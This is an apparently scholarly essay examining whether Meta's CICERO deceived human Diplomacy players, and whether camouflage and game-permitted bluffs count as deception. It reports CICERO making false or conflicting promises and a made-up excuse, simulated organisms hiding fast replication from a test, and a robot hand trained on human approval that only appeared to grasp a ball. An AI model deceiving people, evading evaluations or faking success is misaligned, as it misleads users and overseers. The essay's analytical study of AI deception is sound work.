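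The language model learned to write from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in earlier games. Since people lie in *Diplomacy*, the researchers could not simply label each message with the orders its sender went on to give. A player who promised support and then attacked would have taught the model to promise support whenever it planned an attack. They labelled each message with the orders it seemed to announce instead, and used a second model to infer these. They trained this second model on a "truthful" subset of the games, without the 5% of turns that looked most like lies. (Park and colleagues write that Meta trained CICERO on the truthful subset, but the model that wrote its messages learned from the liars' messages too.)

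The language model still sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan, so CICERO checked each message before sending it. One filter used a model that predicts orders from conversation, and rejected messages that would lower the predicted probability of the planned orders. In 1,013 messages from an early version of CICERO, experts found 20 that contradicted its plan. The filter caught 65% of these and also discarded about a quarter of the sound messages. If the final version made such mistakes equally often, slightly under 1% of the messages it sent would have contradicted its plan, or about 50 across the 40 games. The true figure could be higher, since experts judged 7% of the unfiltered messages inconsistent with the plan in 126 situations they had chosen as interesting.

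Another filter stopped CICERO from giving too much away. For each of eight possible messages, the program estimated how the recipient would respond and how well its own planned orders would then do. If the results differed enough, it discarded the three worst messages. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites CICERO as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent, but this filter did predict how the opponent would react. Although the filter was meant to make CICERO discreet rather than dishonest, it would also tend to keep a misleading message that had passed the other checks if the message led the recipient to act in CICERO's favour.

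CICERO's honesty was also limited in time. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn, so when a message concerned later turns, the orders behind it came from a model that imitated human players. CICERO also recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version at the end of the turn. It had no rule requiring it to warn players if it had told them about an earlier version.

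Nor did it have much reason to keep its word. It chose the orders *a* that maximised

u(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003.

Here u(*a*) is the share of the points that CICERO expected to win, and τ(*a*) is the estimated probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversations. The second term favours keeping promises to the extent that people usually keep theirs. But if people were ten times as likely to stand by an ally as to betray her, betrayal would lower the sum by only 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. An average player's share of the points is 1/7, or about 0.143, so CICERO would betray her for a gain of about 5% of an average share.

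### What Meta claimed

The paper's phrase "largely honest" allows for exceptions, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, made the stronger claim on Twitter that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages corresponded to actions it "currently plans to take".

In the main text of *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues quote only the part of Lewis's post about backstabbing. The rest of the post, which appears in their list of references, makes clear that Lewis was talking about CICERO's plan at the time of each message. Refuting him therefore requires a message that was false when CICERO sent it, not just a promise that CICERO meant to keep but later broke.

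A message from CICERO could also turn out false because CICERO later changed its plan, or because the message concerned something it had no plan about. The messages and final orders are often not enough to tell these possibilities apart, because they don't show what CICERO was planning at each moment. Logged intents would show this. Without them, a researcher could use the code that Meta released to restore the position and conversations just before a message, run the planner many times and see which orders it usually chose.

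### The North Sea promise

In game 438141, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. In an Alignment Forum summary of their survey, they argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned the betrayal with Germany when it made the alliance with England. This argument would be convincing about a person, but it is weaker for CICERO, which made a new plan with every message. It could have dropped the attack while talking to England and returned to it when it next wrote to Germany. Meta also ran each conversation on a separate machine to save time, so a message to one player could lag slightly behind the conversations with the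 others.

The attack may also have been meant for a later turn. In that case, the promise to England would not have described orders the planner had chosen, and the language model would have based it on a prediction of what a human player might do next.

Even so, the transcript shows CICERO, playing France, making two promises it could not both keep. If Germany invaded as agreed, CICERO had to break its promise to one of its partners. Its messages had therefore given at least one of them a false expectation of what France would do, which meets the behavioural definition's requirement of a false belief.

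It seems most likely that the promise to England was false when CICERO made it, though the logged intents would be needed to show this. The language model could see CICERO's conversations with all six opponents, and it had learned from people, who often reassure the player they are about to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the model had difficulty with hostile plans because people rarely announce such plans honestly.

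Park and colleagues write that CICERO planned to build a fake alliance so that England would leave itself undefended. But CICERO's planner chose military orders and did not consider how a conversation might affect a relationship over several turns, so CICERO could send a series of messages that looked like a plot without having planned the series.

### The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia

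CICERO's broken promises are easier to explain as a change of plan when it made them before proposing an attack. In game 438141, it agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both would keep their units out of, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Because the agreement came first, Park and colleagues classify this as betrayal, not premeditated deception.

The transcript shows that CICERO abandoned the agreement, but not whether it planned to respect the zone when it agreed. The intent logged at that moment would settle this for the current turn. If the logged orders kept France's units out of the zone, the message was honest when CICERO sent it. For later turns, CICERO had no considered plan to compare with the message, so the logs would show only what the imitation model predicted.

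In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement with it. This too could be a change of plan, or CICERO could have made a promise about turns it had never planned for. We can't tell from the attack alone, because a player who had always meant to attack would have left the same record.

When the Russian player asked why CICERO had attacked, it replied that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray CICERO. Park and colleagues treat this as CICERO's explanation of its deception, but the language model received only lists of orders, not the planner's reasons for choosing them. Bakhtin and colleagues list explaining its actions among the things CICERO could not control well. The reply may therefore be the kind of excuse a human player would give. It could still happen to be accurate, and the planner's logged predictions would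 show whether it had rated a Russian attack as likely.

A person who makes a sincere promise, then changes her mind and says nothing, has not lied. But her silence may mislead her partner if she knows he is still relying on the promise. CICERO's design made such silence likely because the program could change its plan without having to correct what it had told its partner. A behavioural definition can count this as deception if CICERO did it regularly and benefited from the partner's mistaken trust.

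### The phone call

CICERO's computers once went down for ten minutes. When play resumed, another player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, posted the exchange on Twitter.

No logs are needed to assess this statement. It was false when CICERO sent it, because CICERO has no girlfriend and had made no call. It was also unconnected to any plan, since an intent contains only military orders.

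Bakhtin and colleagues trace such messages to the training games, in which players often chatted about their lives, previous games and problems with the website. The language model copied this chat although it had no information about such things. To limit the problem, the researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet". This filter caught ten messages in a sample of 1,330 unfiltered ones. The girlfriend message got through, but it fits a pattern the researchers had already noticed.

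Park and colleagues call the message a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making the other player more trusting. That is possible, but there is no evidence that CICERO wrote the message to gain trust. The message fits the "pursuit" wording of the definition better than the "means" wording, as does a language model's repetition of common misconceptions.

### How often CICERO broke its word

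Individual cases cannot show whether CICERO was "largely" honest. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO filled the remaining seats. The humans knew they were playing with a bot, but not which opponents it controlled. They marked whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they suspected each message they received.

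The researchers also trained a program to translate messages into *Diplomacy* moves. It recorded a broken commitment when a player committed to a move in a message but did not order that move at the end of the turn. The table gives the results by sender and recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Lies, according to the sender | Suspected lies, according to the recipient |
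|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | Not available | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | Not available | Not available |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | Not available |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |

(Wongkamjan and colleagues give human lying rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent. The table divides each by the messages sent to that kind of recipient.)

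CICERO broke commitments less often than people did, although people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. But only about half of the broken commitments the detector reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. If it was equally accurate for CICERO's messages to humans, about 27 of the 53 reported cases were real and it missed about 11 more. It also checked one move at a time, so it could miss a false promise of a long alliance, the kind that matters most in the survey's cases.

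These rates are per message, and many messages contain no promise, so CICERO must have broken more than 0.8% of its promises. The measure also compares messages only with final orders, so it does not distinguish a false promise from an honest one that CICERO later abandoned. Wongkamjan and colleagues accept this because both kinds of promise affect what the listener believes and does. The reasoning behind the behavioural definition is similar.

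Denis Peskov and colleagues collected about 17,000 messages from *Diplomacy* games for "It Takes Two to Lie" (2020). The human players marked about 5% of their own messages as lies. Humans in the 2024 games marked a similar share, 4.3%. Lying is thus a regular but fairly small part of how people negotiate in this game. Nobody has a comparable figure for CICERO, which could not mark its own lies.

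Some of the same researchers continued this work in "Should I Trust You?" (2025). Their method extracts the deal a player proposes and uses a game-playing program's estimates to work out who would gain from it, which helps identify offers that are too good to be true. It raised fewer false alarms than a language model that judged the messages directly. They developed it to detect human deception, so the results do not show how often CICERO deceived people.

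On this evidence, "largely honest" is a defensible description of CICERO's statements about its moves, at least compared with human players. "Expert liar" is harder to justify, because Park and colleagues found real failures by searching through the games but did not measure how common they were. Lewis's claim that all of CICERO's messages matched its current plans is too strong, since Meta's own tests found that some did not.

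Meta did not defend the honesty claims in detail when the journal version of the survey appeared in May 2024. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that CICERO was purely a research project, trained only to play *Diplomacy*, and that Meta had no plans to use it in its products. These points are relevant to how much harm CICERO could do, and therefore to the survey's case for overseeing such research, but not to whether CICERO misled people.

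### What the opponents knew

CICERO's opponents in the 2022 league also wrongly believed that they were playing only against people. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell players that an AI was in their games. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, no message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had noticed. One player voiced a suspicion afterwards. When the experiment was over, the researchers told all the players and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

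They gave two reasons for the secrecy. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they thought people would treat a known bot differently. In earlier experiments without conversation, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. If league players would have done the same, their mistaken belief that CICERO was human helped it win points.

The false belief that CICERO was human was more widespread than any the survey describes, and it fits the behavioural definition well. But Meta's researchers were largely responsible for it, since they entered CICERO anonymously and chose not to disclose that it was a program. CICERO maintained the impression by writing as a human player would, and the girlfriend message was an unusually direct example.

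Disclosure made a difference in the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran. The human players became fairly good at identifying CICERO by the end, and they lied to it more than twice as often as to each other. A copy of CICERO still won 20 of the 24 games. Copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so the expected number of wins would be about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. CICERO therefore did not need to pass as human to win, although its results in the league might have been worse if its opponents had known they were playing an AI.

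### How a promise differs from a bluff

It is debatable what false belief a poker bluff creates, because a bet has no agreed meaning beyond the chips it adds to the pot. CICERO's promise to England is a much clearer case, because it described what France would do, and England could act on it and be wrong. This case also doesn't depend on counting a small change in someone's confidence as a false belief.

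*Diplomacy* players expect some lies, just as poker players expect bluffs, but their suspicion did not protect them very well. In the 2024 games, people suspected that 162 messages from other humans were lies, yet they identified only five of the 45 lies those humans told. There is no obvious reason why players would be much better at spotting CICERO's lies.

It is less certain that CICERO's false messages helped it to win. Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped it to an overwhelming victory in game 438141, but they do not show that CICERO would have done worse without deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of CICERO and found that the most useful form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Conversation may matter more against people, who can be persuaded in ways that CICERO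 cannot. In the 2024 games, though, only 10.9% of CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded, compared with 21.1% of those made by other humans. It is therefore harder to show that CICERO's promises meet the "means" part of the definition than that they caused false beliefs.

CICERO differs most clearly from the other two programs in what its developers wanted. Pluribus bluffed because bluffing is part of playing poker well, and its developers had no reason to prevent it. Many players would say the same of backstabbing in *Diplomacy*, but Meta's researchers set out to build a program that would win without backstabbing. They chose its training labels and filters partly for this purpose, though they did not fully succeed.

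## Does the definition count camouflage as deception?

CICERO, Pluribus and AlphaStar all did something that could mislead an opponent, whereas a stick insect can mislead a predator just by looking like a twig. If the 2023 definition also counts the insect as deceptive, we learn less about an AI system from hearing it called deceptive than most readers would assume.

This objection comes mainly from the wording of the definition. Smith and colleagues come close to making it when they use the stick insect as an example of what they do not mean by strategic deception. But they do not criticise the survey, and they cite it in support of their own definition. The objection also holds only if camouflage is not deception, which many biologists would dispute.

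### How biologists use the word

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell divided animal deception into four levels. Camouflage is on the lowest, along with the false eyespots on some butterflies' wings, because the animal cannot help looking as it does. On the second level, an animal performs an inborn routine in response to another animal, as when a threatened opossum plays dead. The third level requires learning by trial and error. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. On the highest level, an animal acts on what it thinks another animal believes. A chimpanzee does this if it misleads its group to keep them away from food.

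Searcy and Nowicki's definition, which Kenton and colleagues adapted for AI, also has room for camouflage. It has three conditions:

1. A receiver registers something from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller, and that would be appropriate if what it registered meant that X was the case.
3. X is not the case.

A bird sees the thin brown shape of a stick insect and flies on. This response benefits the insect and would be right if the shape meant that there was a twig, but there is no twig.

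One difficulty is that an insect's body may not be a signal. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use a common definition of a signal as something that evolved because it changes how others behave, and that works because the receiver's response evolved too. Birds have not evolved a response to twig-shaped insects, and the disguise works because it doesn't trigger their evolved response to insects. Artiga and Paternotte conclude that deception does not require signals, so they can still call camouflage deceptive. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis keep the link with signals by treating a real twig as a "degenerate sender", whose message the insect copies.

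### Is hiding a form of deceiving?

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by its function. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them for the pumping, so only pumping is their function. People's behaviour can instead get its function from an intention.

This separates deception from error without requiring every deceiver to have intentions. Some capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls to draw dominant monkeys away from food. A capuchin that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator also misleads the others, but its call is a mistake, because alarm calls did not evolve to misinform.

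They define something as deceptive if it misinforms and has the function of either causing a "misinformative state" or keeping another organism from acquiring some piece of information. They count several kinds of camouflage as deceptive. In masquerade, a predator sees the animal but takes it for something else, such as a twig. In background matching, the predator doesn't notice the animal. Other patterns mislead a predator about the animal's outline, speed or path.

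The weak point is the term "misinformative". One could use a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, on which the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ (P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*)).

On this view, a signal misinforms if it makes something false more probable or something true less probable. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, and both taste unpleasant. Suppose that a tenth of the butterflies a bird meets are monarchs, a tenth are viceroys, and the rest look different. When the bird sees a monarch, the probability that it is looking at a viceroy rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The pattern therefore carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of misinformation. Yet the bird knows more than before, and it is right to leave the butterfly alone.

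The unlucky poker player raised the same problem, because his honest bet also made something false more probable. Skyrms's own definition avoids it here because it also requires that deception benefit the sender and harm the receiver, and the bird is not harmed. Artiga and Paternotte had rejected those conditions, partly because some white lies benefit the listener.

In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte respond to this kind of objection, which they attribute to Jonathan Birch and to Fallis and Lewis. They now require a deceptive trait to have the function of causing a state with false content by partially copying something else. A stick insect still qualifies because it makes the bird represent a twig where there is none, but the monarch does not, since its pattern at most hides which of the two species is present.

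Artiga and Paternotte also withdraw the clause about keeping information from others. Deceiving now means causing or maintaining a false representation, and preventing a true one isn't enough. Background matching therefore counts as deception only if the predator has something like the thought that there is no prey around, which the camouflage then maintains. Otherwise the camouflage only hides the prey. Artiga and Paternotte say the issue doesn't matter much, which is fair in biology, where calling an animal deceptive doesn't affect how anyone treats it.

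Philosophers have since extended the functional approach from animals to people. Vladimir Krstić, who wrote *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, at first understood deception as a kind of manipulation. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he credits Fallis, and Artiga and Paternotte, with changing his mind. These philosophers consider it a strength for a definition to cover both insects and people.

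### A stick insect and the four clauses

The insect's resemblance to a twig is at least as systematic as any bluff. *AI Deception*, the 2023 survey, explains "systematic" in terms of regular patterns of behaviour, which might exclude an insect's appearance but would not exclude all camouflage. Katydids, which are insects related to grasshoppers, also improve their disguise through behaviour, by keeping still in certain positions.

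Whether camouflage causes a false belief depends on how it works, as the table shows.

| Case | Effect on the bird | Deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's later account? | Meets the survey's "false belief" clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird sees a stick insect and takes it for a twig | It acquires a false belief | Yes | Yes |
| A bird that thinks a tree holds no prey overlooks a gecko on the bark | It keeps a false belief | Yes | Only if sustaining a belief counts as inducing it |
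| A bird with no view about prey overlooks the gecko | It fails to acquire a true belief | No | No |

The definition requires the target to have beliefs, and the table assumes that birds do. Park and colleagues' appendix quotes a theory that requires little for a belief. On this theory, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A hungry bird that flies past a stick insect acts in a way that would suit its desires if the insect were a twig, so on this theory it falsely believes that the insect is a twig.

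However, the same theory makes it hard to distinguish the last two rows of the table. A bird that overlooks the gecko and flies on also acts in a way that would be appropriate if there were no prey on the tree, so one could say it believes there is none, even if it has never considered the question. If that is enough for a belief, preventing a true belief will often amount to causing a false one, and the definition covers most camouflage.

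The next clause requires the false belief to arise in the pursuit of some outcome, or as a means to it. Park and colleagues do not require AI systems to have goals. They look for a regular connection between the false beliefs and some outcome that the system's training or operation promotes. The insect does not pursue anything by being thin and brown, but natural selection plays much the same part for it as training does for a program. Insects that birds mistook for twigs survived more often, and their descendants inherited the shape. If the chips that Pluribus won in training can count as the outcome of its bluffs, then survival can count as the outcome of the insect's disguise.

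The insect meets this clause better than one of the survey's own cases, a language model that repeats a common misconception. The insect has its shape because the shape fools birds, so fooling them is the shape's function. Fooling readers doesn't explain why the model repeats the misconception. Artiga and Paternotte's test would therefore count the insect as deceptive but not the model, while the wording in the survey's abstract includes both.

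The last clause does not exclude camouflage, because survival is an outcome other than the truth. A stick insect therefore meets all four clauses if birds have beliefs and an evolved function counts as pursuing an outcome.

Park and colleagues could reply that they are defining deception for AI systems. The version of the definition in their appendix begins with "an AI system", so it does not apply to insects. This is a fair reading, but it leaves open whether an AI system can mislead people in the way that camouflage does.

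Their comparison with a human gives a different answer from the definition. A woman who looks ten years younger than she is will regularly give strangers a false belief about her age, and she may benefit from it. Nobody would call her deceptive because of her face. To be deceptive, she would have to do something, such as let an employer keep believing she was younger when her age mattered. By this comparison, a feature that its bearer can't control is not deception, even if it misleads many people.

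### Does requiring a benefit keep camouflage out?

Researchers led from Peking University restored the condition that the deceiver must benefit in *AI Deception*, the survey of November 2025. They describe an exchange at a time *t*, in which a signaller emits a signal Y*ₜ*. The receiver forms a belief X*ₜ* and then takes an action A*ₜ*. The signal is deceptive if:

1. the action brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit, whether immediate or later, direct or indirect;
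2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, allowing for limits on the receiver's reasoning;
3. the belief is "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief", though it need not be false.

The time index lets the definition cover a series of signals. The survey calls the exchange sustained deception if these signals keep the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that increases, or could increase, the signaller's benefit.

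Requiring that the deceiver benefit does not exclude the stick insect, which survives because the bird leaves. It would exclude hardly any camouflage, since natural selection usually preserves a disguise because it helps the animal that has it. The requirement does rule out deception that harms the deceiver. Some people will tell a lie that hurts them a little and helps someone else a lot, but Artiga and Paternotte could find no real examples in other species and had to invent some.

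The second condition doesn't exclude the insect either, because ignoring a twig is rational for a bird looking for food. The third condition does exclude it, because it compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, and a stick insect presumably has no belief about whether it is a twig.

Camouflage is outside the 2025 survey's formal definition of deception but inside its informal one. The survey's summary covers signals that "systematically induce false beliefs", change what the receiver does and benefit the sender, and a camouflaged insect's appearance does all three. The survey also names mimicry among the cases that the basic functional approach captures. The formal definition seems to exclude camouflage by an accident of wording, because the survey says that its definition avoids assumptions about the model's intent. The same wording would exclude an AI system without beliefs,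 which is surely unintended.

The survey has a better test for excluding camouflage, though it uses the test to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model makes up false content without any strategy. The signs of deception are that the false signal recurs in similar contexts, changes what the receiver believes and does, and becomes more likely when it is more useful to the signaller.

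A stick insect shows the first two signs but not the third, at least within its own lifetime. It looks just as much like a twig when no bird is near. Over many generations, the shape does become more common because it is useful. Requiring all three signs within the life of a single system would exclude fixed appearances without assuming anything about beliefs or intentions.

### Camouflage in AI systems

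Smith and colleagues give the generative adversarial network as an AI counterpart to the stick insect. One program, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The generator tricks the discriminator in a sense, but it does not decide to do so when it produces an image and, like the insect, cannot stop.

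They call both cases passive deception. Their next level is conditioned deception, in which the behaviour responds to circumstances but could be a simple reflex. This level merges Mitchell's two middle levels, because the difference between inborn and learned behaviour has no clear equivalent in a trained model. Their highest level, complex or tactical deception, requires acting because of the effect on another's mental state.

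Smith and colleagues limit their paper to the highest level of deception for a practical reason. Developers can measure simpler kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery, and train a model to do less of it, but a system that knew it was being observed and was trying to deceive its developers might undermine those measurements. The paper shows that passive deception is the wrong target for a detector of scheming, though Smith and colleagues accept that it and other lower levels can cause serious problems.

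Whether the image generator meets the 2023 definition depends on whom it deceives. The discriminator is a program, and it is doubtful that it has beliefs. A person who mistakes a generated image for a photograph has a false belief, but that belief played no part in the training. The false belief is at most a by-product, which the looser "pursuit" wording might include but the "means" wording would not.

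Park and colleagues seem to have wanted to exclude such cases. They write in their introduction that neither deepfakes nor chatbots' made-up answers in themselves involve an AI system "systematically manipulating other agents", and that their subject is a separate source of false information. This suggests that they too see a difference between producing something misleading and deceiving someone. But their definition doesn't clearly express this difference, because "systematically causing false beliefs" is weaker than "manipulating".

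### The simulated organisms and the robot hand

Two of the survey's own cases are closer to camouflage than to anything in *Diplomacy*. In one, digital organisms hid their fast replication from a test meant to eliminate fast replicators. Park and colleagues write that the organisms learned to "play dead".

The comparison with an opossum playing dead is apt, because an organism that replicates slowly only during a test must be responding to some difference between the test and its normal surroundings, whereas a stick insect's disguise is fixed. But there is no reason to think the organism represented the test as a test, or had any information about what the researchers believed. Selection could have produced this pattern by removing the organisms that replicated quickly during tests.

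Park and colleagues also compare the organisms with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted little in emissions tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level on the road. The organisms behaved similarly, but Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, so people were using the cars to deceive. Nobody planned the organisms' behaviour, so if there was a deceiver, it had to be the organisms themselves.

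It is also unclear whom the organisms deceived. The test has no beliefs in any ordinary sense, though the 2025 survey explicitly allows an evaluation system to be the receiver. A researcher who trusted the test would have had a false belief about how fast the organisms replicated. That belief could have helped them indirectly, because he would have had no reason to replace the test. But the test result spared them directly, and would have done so even if nobody had looked at it.

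In the other case, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Reviewers, watching from a single camera angle, repeatedly chose between two of the system's attempts, and training favoured the ones they preferred. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so the hand appeared to have grasped the ball when it had not touched it.

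The hovering hand fits the 2023 definition better than most cases in the survey. The reviewers were people who could hold false beliefs, and they approved the behaviour because they were mistaken about it. The case also fits Artiga and Paternotte's account of deceptive mimicry. The hand was a partial copy of a grasping hand. It made the reviewers see a grasp that had not happened, and training preserved the behaviour because it had this effect.

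Yet the system seems to have been no more aware of its audience than a stick insect is. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the deception emerged without the system being "explicitly aware of the human evaluator", and they attribute it to the training setup. If someone had switched off the camera after training, the hand would probably have kept hovering in the same place. The illusion depended on the camera's viewpoint, as an insect's disguise depends on the eyesight of the birds that hunt it.

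Excluding everything that resembles camouflage would also exclude the robot hand, which learned from training on human approval to look successful instead of being successful. Developers need to know about that, whether or not they call it deception. But a second camera would probably have exposed the trick, and the system could not have noticed the camera and adapted to it without more training. On Smith and colleagues' argument, developers can find and correct this kind of failure by ordinary means.

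### Grading the cases

A defender of the broad definition can reply that biologists apply the word "deception" to both stick insects and chimpanzees without confusing them, because they also say what level of deception they mean. Researchers could do the same for AI systems. The table applies Smith and colleagues' three levels to the cases above and to a chimpanzee called Yeroen, who hurt his hand in a fight and afterwards limped only when his rival was around.

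| Case | Does the misleading feature vary with circumstances? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Stick insect | No | Passive |
| Image generator | No | Passive |
| Robot hand | Probably not | Passive |
| Simulated organisms | Yes, it appears only during the test | Conditioned |
| Yeroen | Yes, it appears only near the rival | Conditioned or tactical |

Yeroen's case shows that the upper levels are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. He may have understood what his rival would think, or he may have learned that limping near the rival prevented attacks.

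The reply has some force, but it overstates how much biologists agree. Artiga and Paternotte complain of "a whole range of different and usually incompatible definitions", and specialists still argue about whether camouflage is a kind of mimicry. Biologists can accept this disagreement because little depends on resolving it, and nobody proposes to base regulation on their definitions.

Park and colleagues propose regulating AI systems that can deceive, but they only begin to grade them. They call strategic deception the standard case, describe flattery and imitation as more complex, and note that only some of their cases are best explained by a system representing what the user believes. These distinctions do not affect their recommendation of strict regulatory scrutiny for systems capable of any of these kinds of deception. Mitchell's levels keep "deception" useful as a broad term in biology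 because biologists draw different conclusions about a stick insect and a chimpanzee. To get the same benefit, the survey would have to state the level of each case and vary its recommendations accordingly.

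## Is it deception if the rules of the game allow it?

The rules of poker, *StarCraft II* and *Diplomacy* allow bluffs, feints and broken promises, and some critics of Park and colleagues think the survey should have given this more weight. Five academics commented on the journal version in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* (2024). One of them, Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, said that bluffing is as common in poker as backstabbing is among human *Diplomacy* players. He said the important thing is for human players to know that their opponents, including AI ones, might deceive them.

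Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London said the systems were "performing as they are supposed to", because their designers built them to do well in games where deception can be an advantage. He asked which was more deceptive, a system trained to excel at these games or the company that "tried to persuade us that such system wouldn't lie to win".

The linguist Mark Liberman pointed out in *AI deception?*, a June 2024 post on the blog Language Log, that people have written programs to play poker and bridge for decades. Humans bluff and manipulate each other when they play these games, yet nobody described the programs in the human terms now used for AI systems. He concluded that there is more to consider than how the programs behave, but not that today's descriptions are wrong.

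These remarks could mean that an act the rules permit is not deception, that it is deception but not wrong, or that it is no evidence of how a system would behave outside the game. Only the first claim challenges the 2023 definition, which has no clause about rules. Someone who accepts the definition can still think that permitted deception is harmless or is no guide to behaviour outside the game, and so reject the survey's alarm. That seems to be roughly Rovatsos's position on games, since he says that players may be "deceived", though he also thinks that AI systems have no concept of deceiving.

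### Does permission remove the false belief?

People who write about games usually call a deceptive move "deception" even when the rules allow it. Under the laws of bridge published by the Polish Bridge Union, a player "may appropriately attempt to deceive an opponent through a call or play". *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophy paper, describes bluffing as "essentially nothing more than a type of deception". Holt (2026), in *I shall feint*, counts feints, trick plays and no-look passes as deceptions that sport permits and spectators admire.

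Usage alone doesn't settle the question, but there is a better reason to think that permission makes no difference. Suppose the players in the one-bet poker game had agreed never to bluff. If the bettor broke the agreement, the caller would be certain that she had a winning hand. When the rules allow bluffing and she bluffs at the equilibrium rate, he is only two thirds sure. Knowing that she is allowed to bluff puts him on guard, which weakens his false belief but does not remove it. A friend could have put him on guard just as well by telling him that she was about to break the agreement, and her bluff would still have been against the rules. Permission therefore affects his beliefs only by changing what he expects.

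Another argument is that an act stops being deceptive once everyone expects it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, asks whether a predator that copies its prey's mating signal is still being deceptive when the prey's responses already take the risk of a predator into account. The post quotes Fallis and Lewis, who say that the signal seems deceptive but is not. If they are right, a bluff that opponents have fully allowed for may not be deceptive either. The reason would be how we measure false beliefs rather than consent, since the prey never agreed to anything.

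Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, argues the other way. He imagines a salesman, Zach, who tells a customer that his boss has ruled out any discount, though she would give almost anything to place the machine. Some defenders of such lies say that both sides have tacitly agreed that these statements need not be true. Sherwood replies that, if so, it should make no difference if Zach said this aloud. But if Zach added that what he was saying "may or may not be true", his refusal would lose its force, so he must hope that the customer will at least partly believe him.

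Sherwood is right about Zach's hopes, but a falsehood that the rules openly permit can still mislead people if enough of what they hear is true. The caller in the one-bet game knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs, yet her bet still makes him more confident that she has a winning hand. Similarly, everyone in *Diplomacy* knows that players may lie, but most messages are honest, so it makes sense to give promises some weight.

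### When a false statement is not a lie

The rules of a game have more effect on whether a statement is a lie than on whether it is deceptive. The psychologist Paul Ekman argues that a poker bluff is not a lie because the rules notify players that deception will occur, but he still calls the bluff deception.

The philosopher Thomas Carson develops this distinction in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993). His example is a seller who says that $90,000 is the lowest price he will accept for his house, though he would take $80,000. By the usual dictionary definition this is a lie, because it is a deliberate falsehood meant to deceive. Carson thinks it usually isn't one, because a liar must also warrant the truth of what he says. To warrant a statement is to promise or guarantee, openly or implicitly, that it is true, according to *Lying and Deception*, a review of his later book on the subject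 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People in negotiations don't normally warrant statements about their bargaining position.

Carson's intentional definition of deception has no such condition. If the buyer believes the seller about the $90,000, the seller has deceived him without lying. It is also possible to lie without deceiving. A frightened witness who falsely testifies that he did not see a murder has lied, even if he does not want the jury to believe him and only wants the murderer to leave him alone.

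Carson applies the same reasoning to *Risk*, a board game of conquest, and concludes that players who misstate their intentions are not lying. He admits that this may sound odd, and says that most people have no strong view on it before thinking about it philosophically. *Diplomacy* is similar enough that CICERO's promise to defend England was probably not a lie on his account, whatever CICERO was planning at the time. This is another reason to doubt Park and colleagues' description of CICERO as an "expert liar". It casts doubt on whether CICERO deceived England only if deception must be intentional, as Carson insists.

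### What consent excuses

The claim that permitted deception is not wrong has a long history in business ethics. In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968), Albert Carr argued that business has the ethics of a game, particularly poker, and that these differ from the ethics of private life. According to Sherwood, Carr thought that business follows a "ritualized" convention that does not require truth, and that managers' only moral duty is to obey the law. The Theology of Work Project takes him to mean that a bluff is not deception, because everyone knows the rules. His argument is more plausible if it means that nobody who knows the rules can fairly complain about a bluff.

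Carr's critics mostly attack the comparison between business and poker.

- *Of Dice and Men* objects that he treats "games" and "poker" as interchangeable, although only some games involve bluffing.
- Carson points out that a poker player bluffs without words, for instance by raising on a weak hand, whereas a bluff in business is often a false statement.
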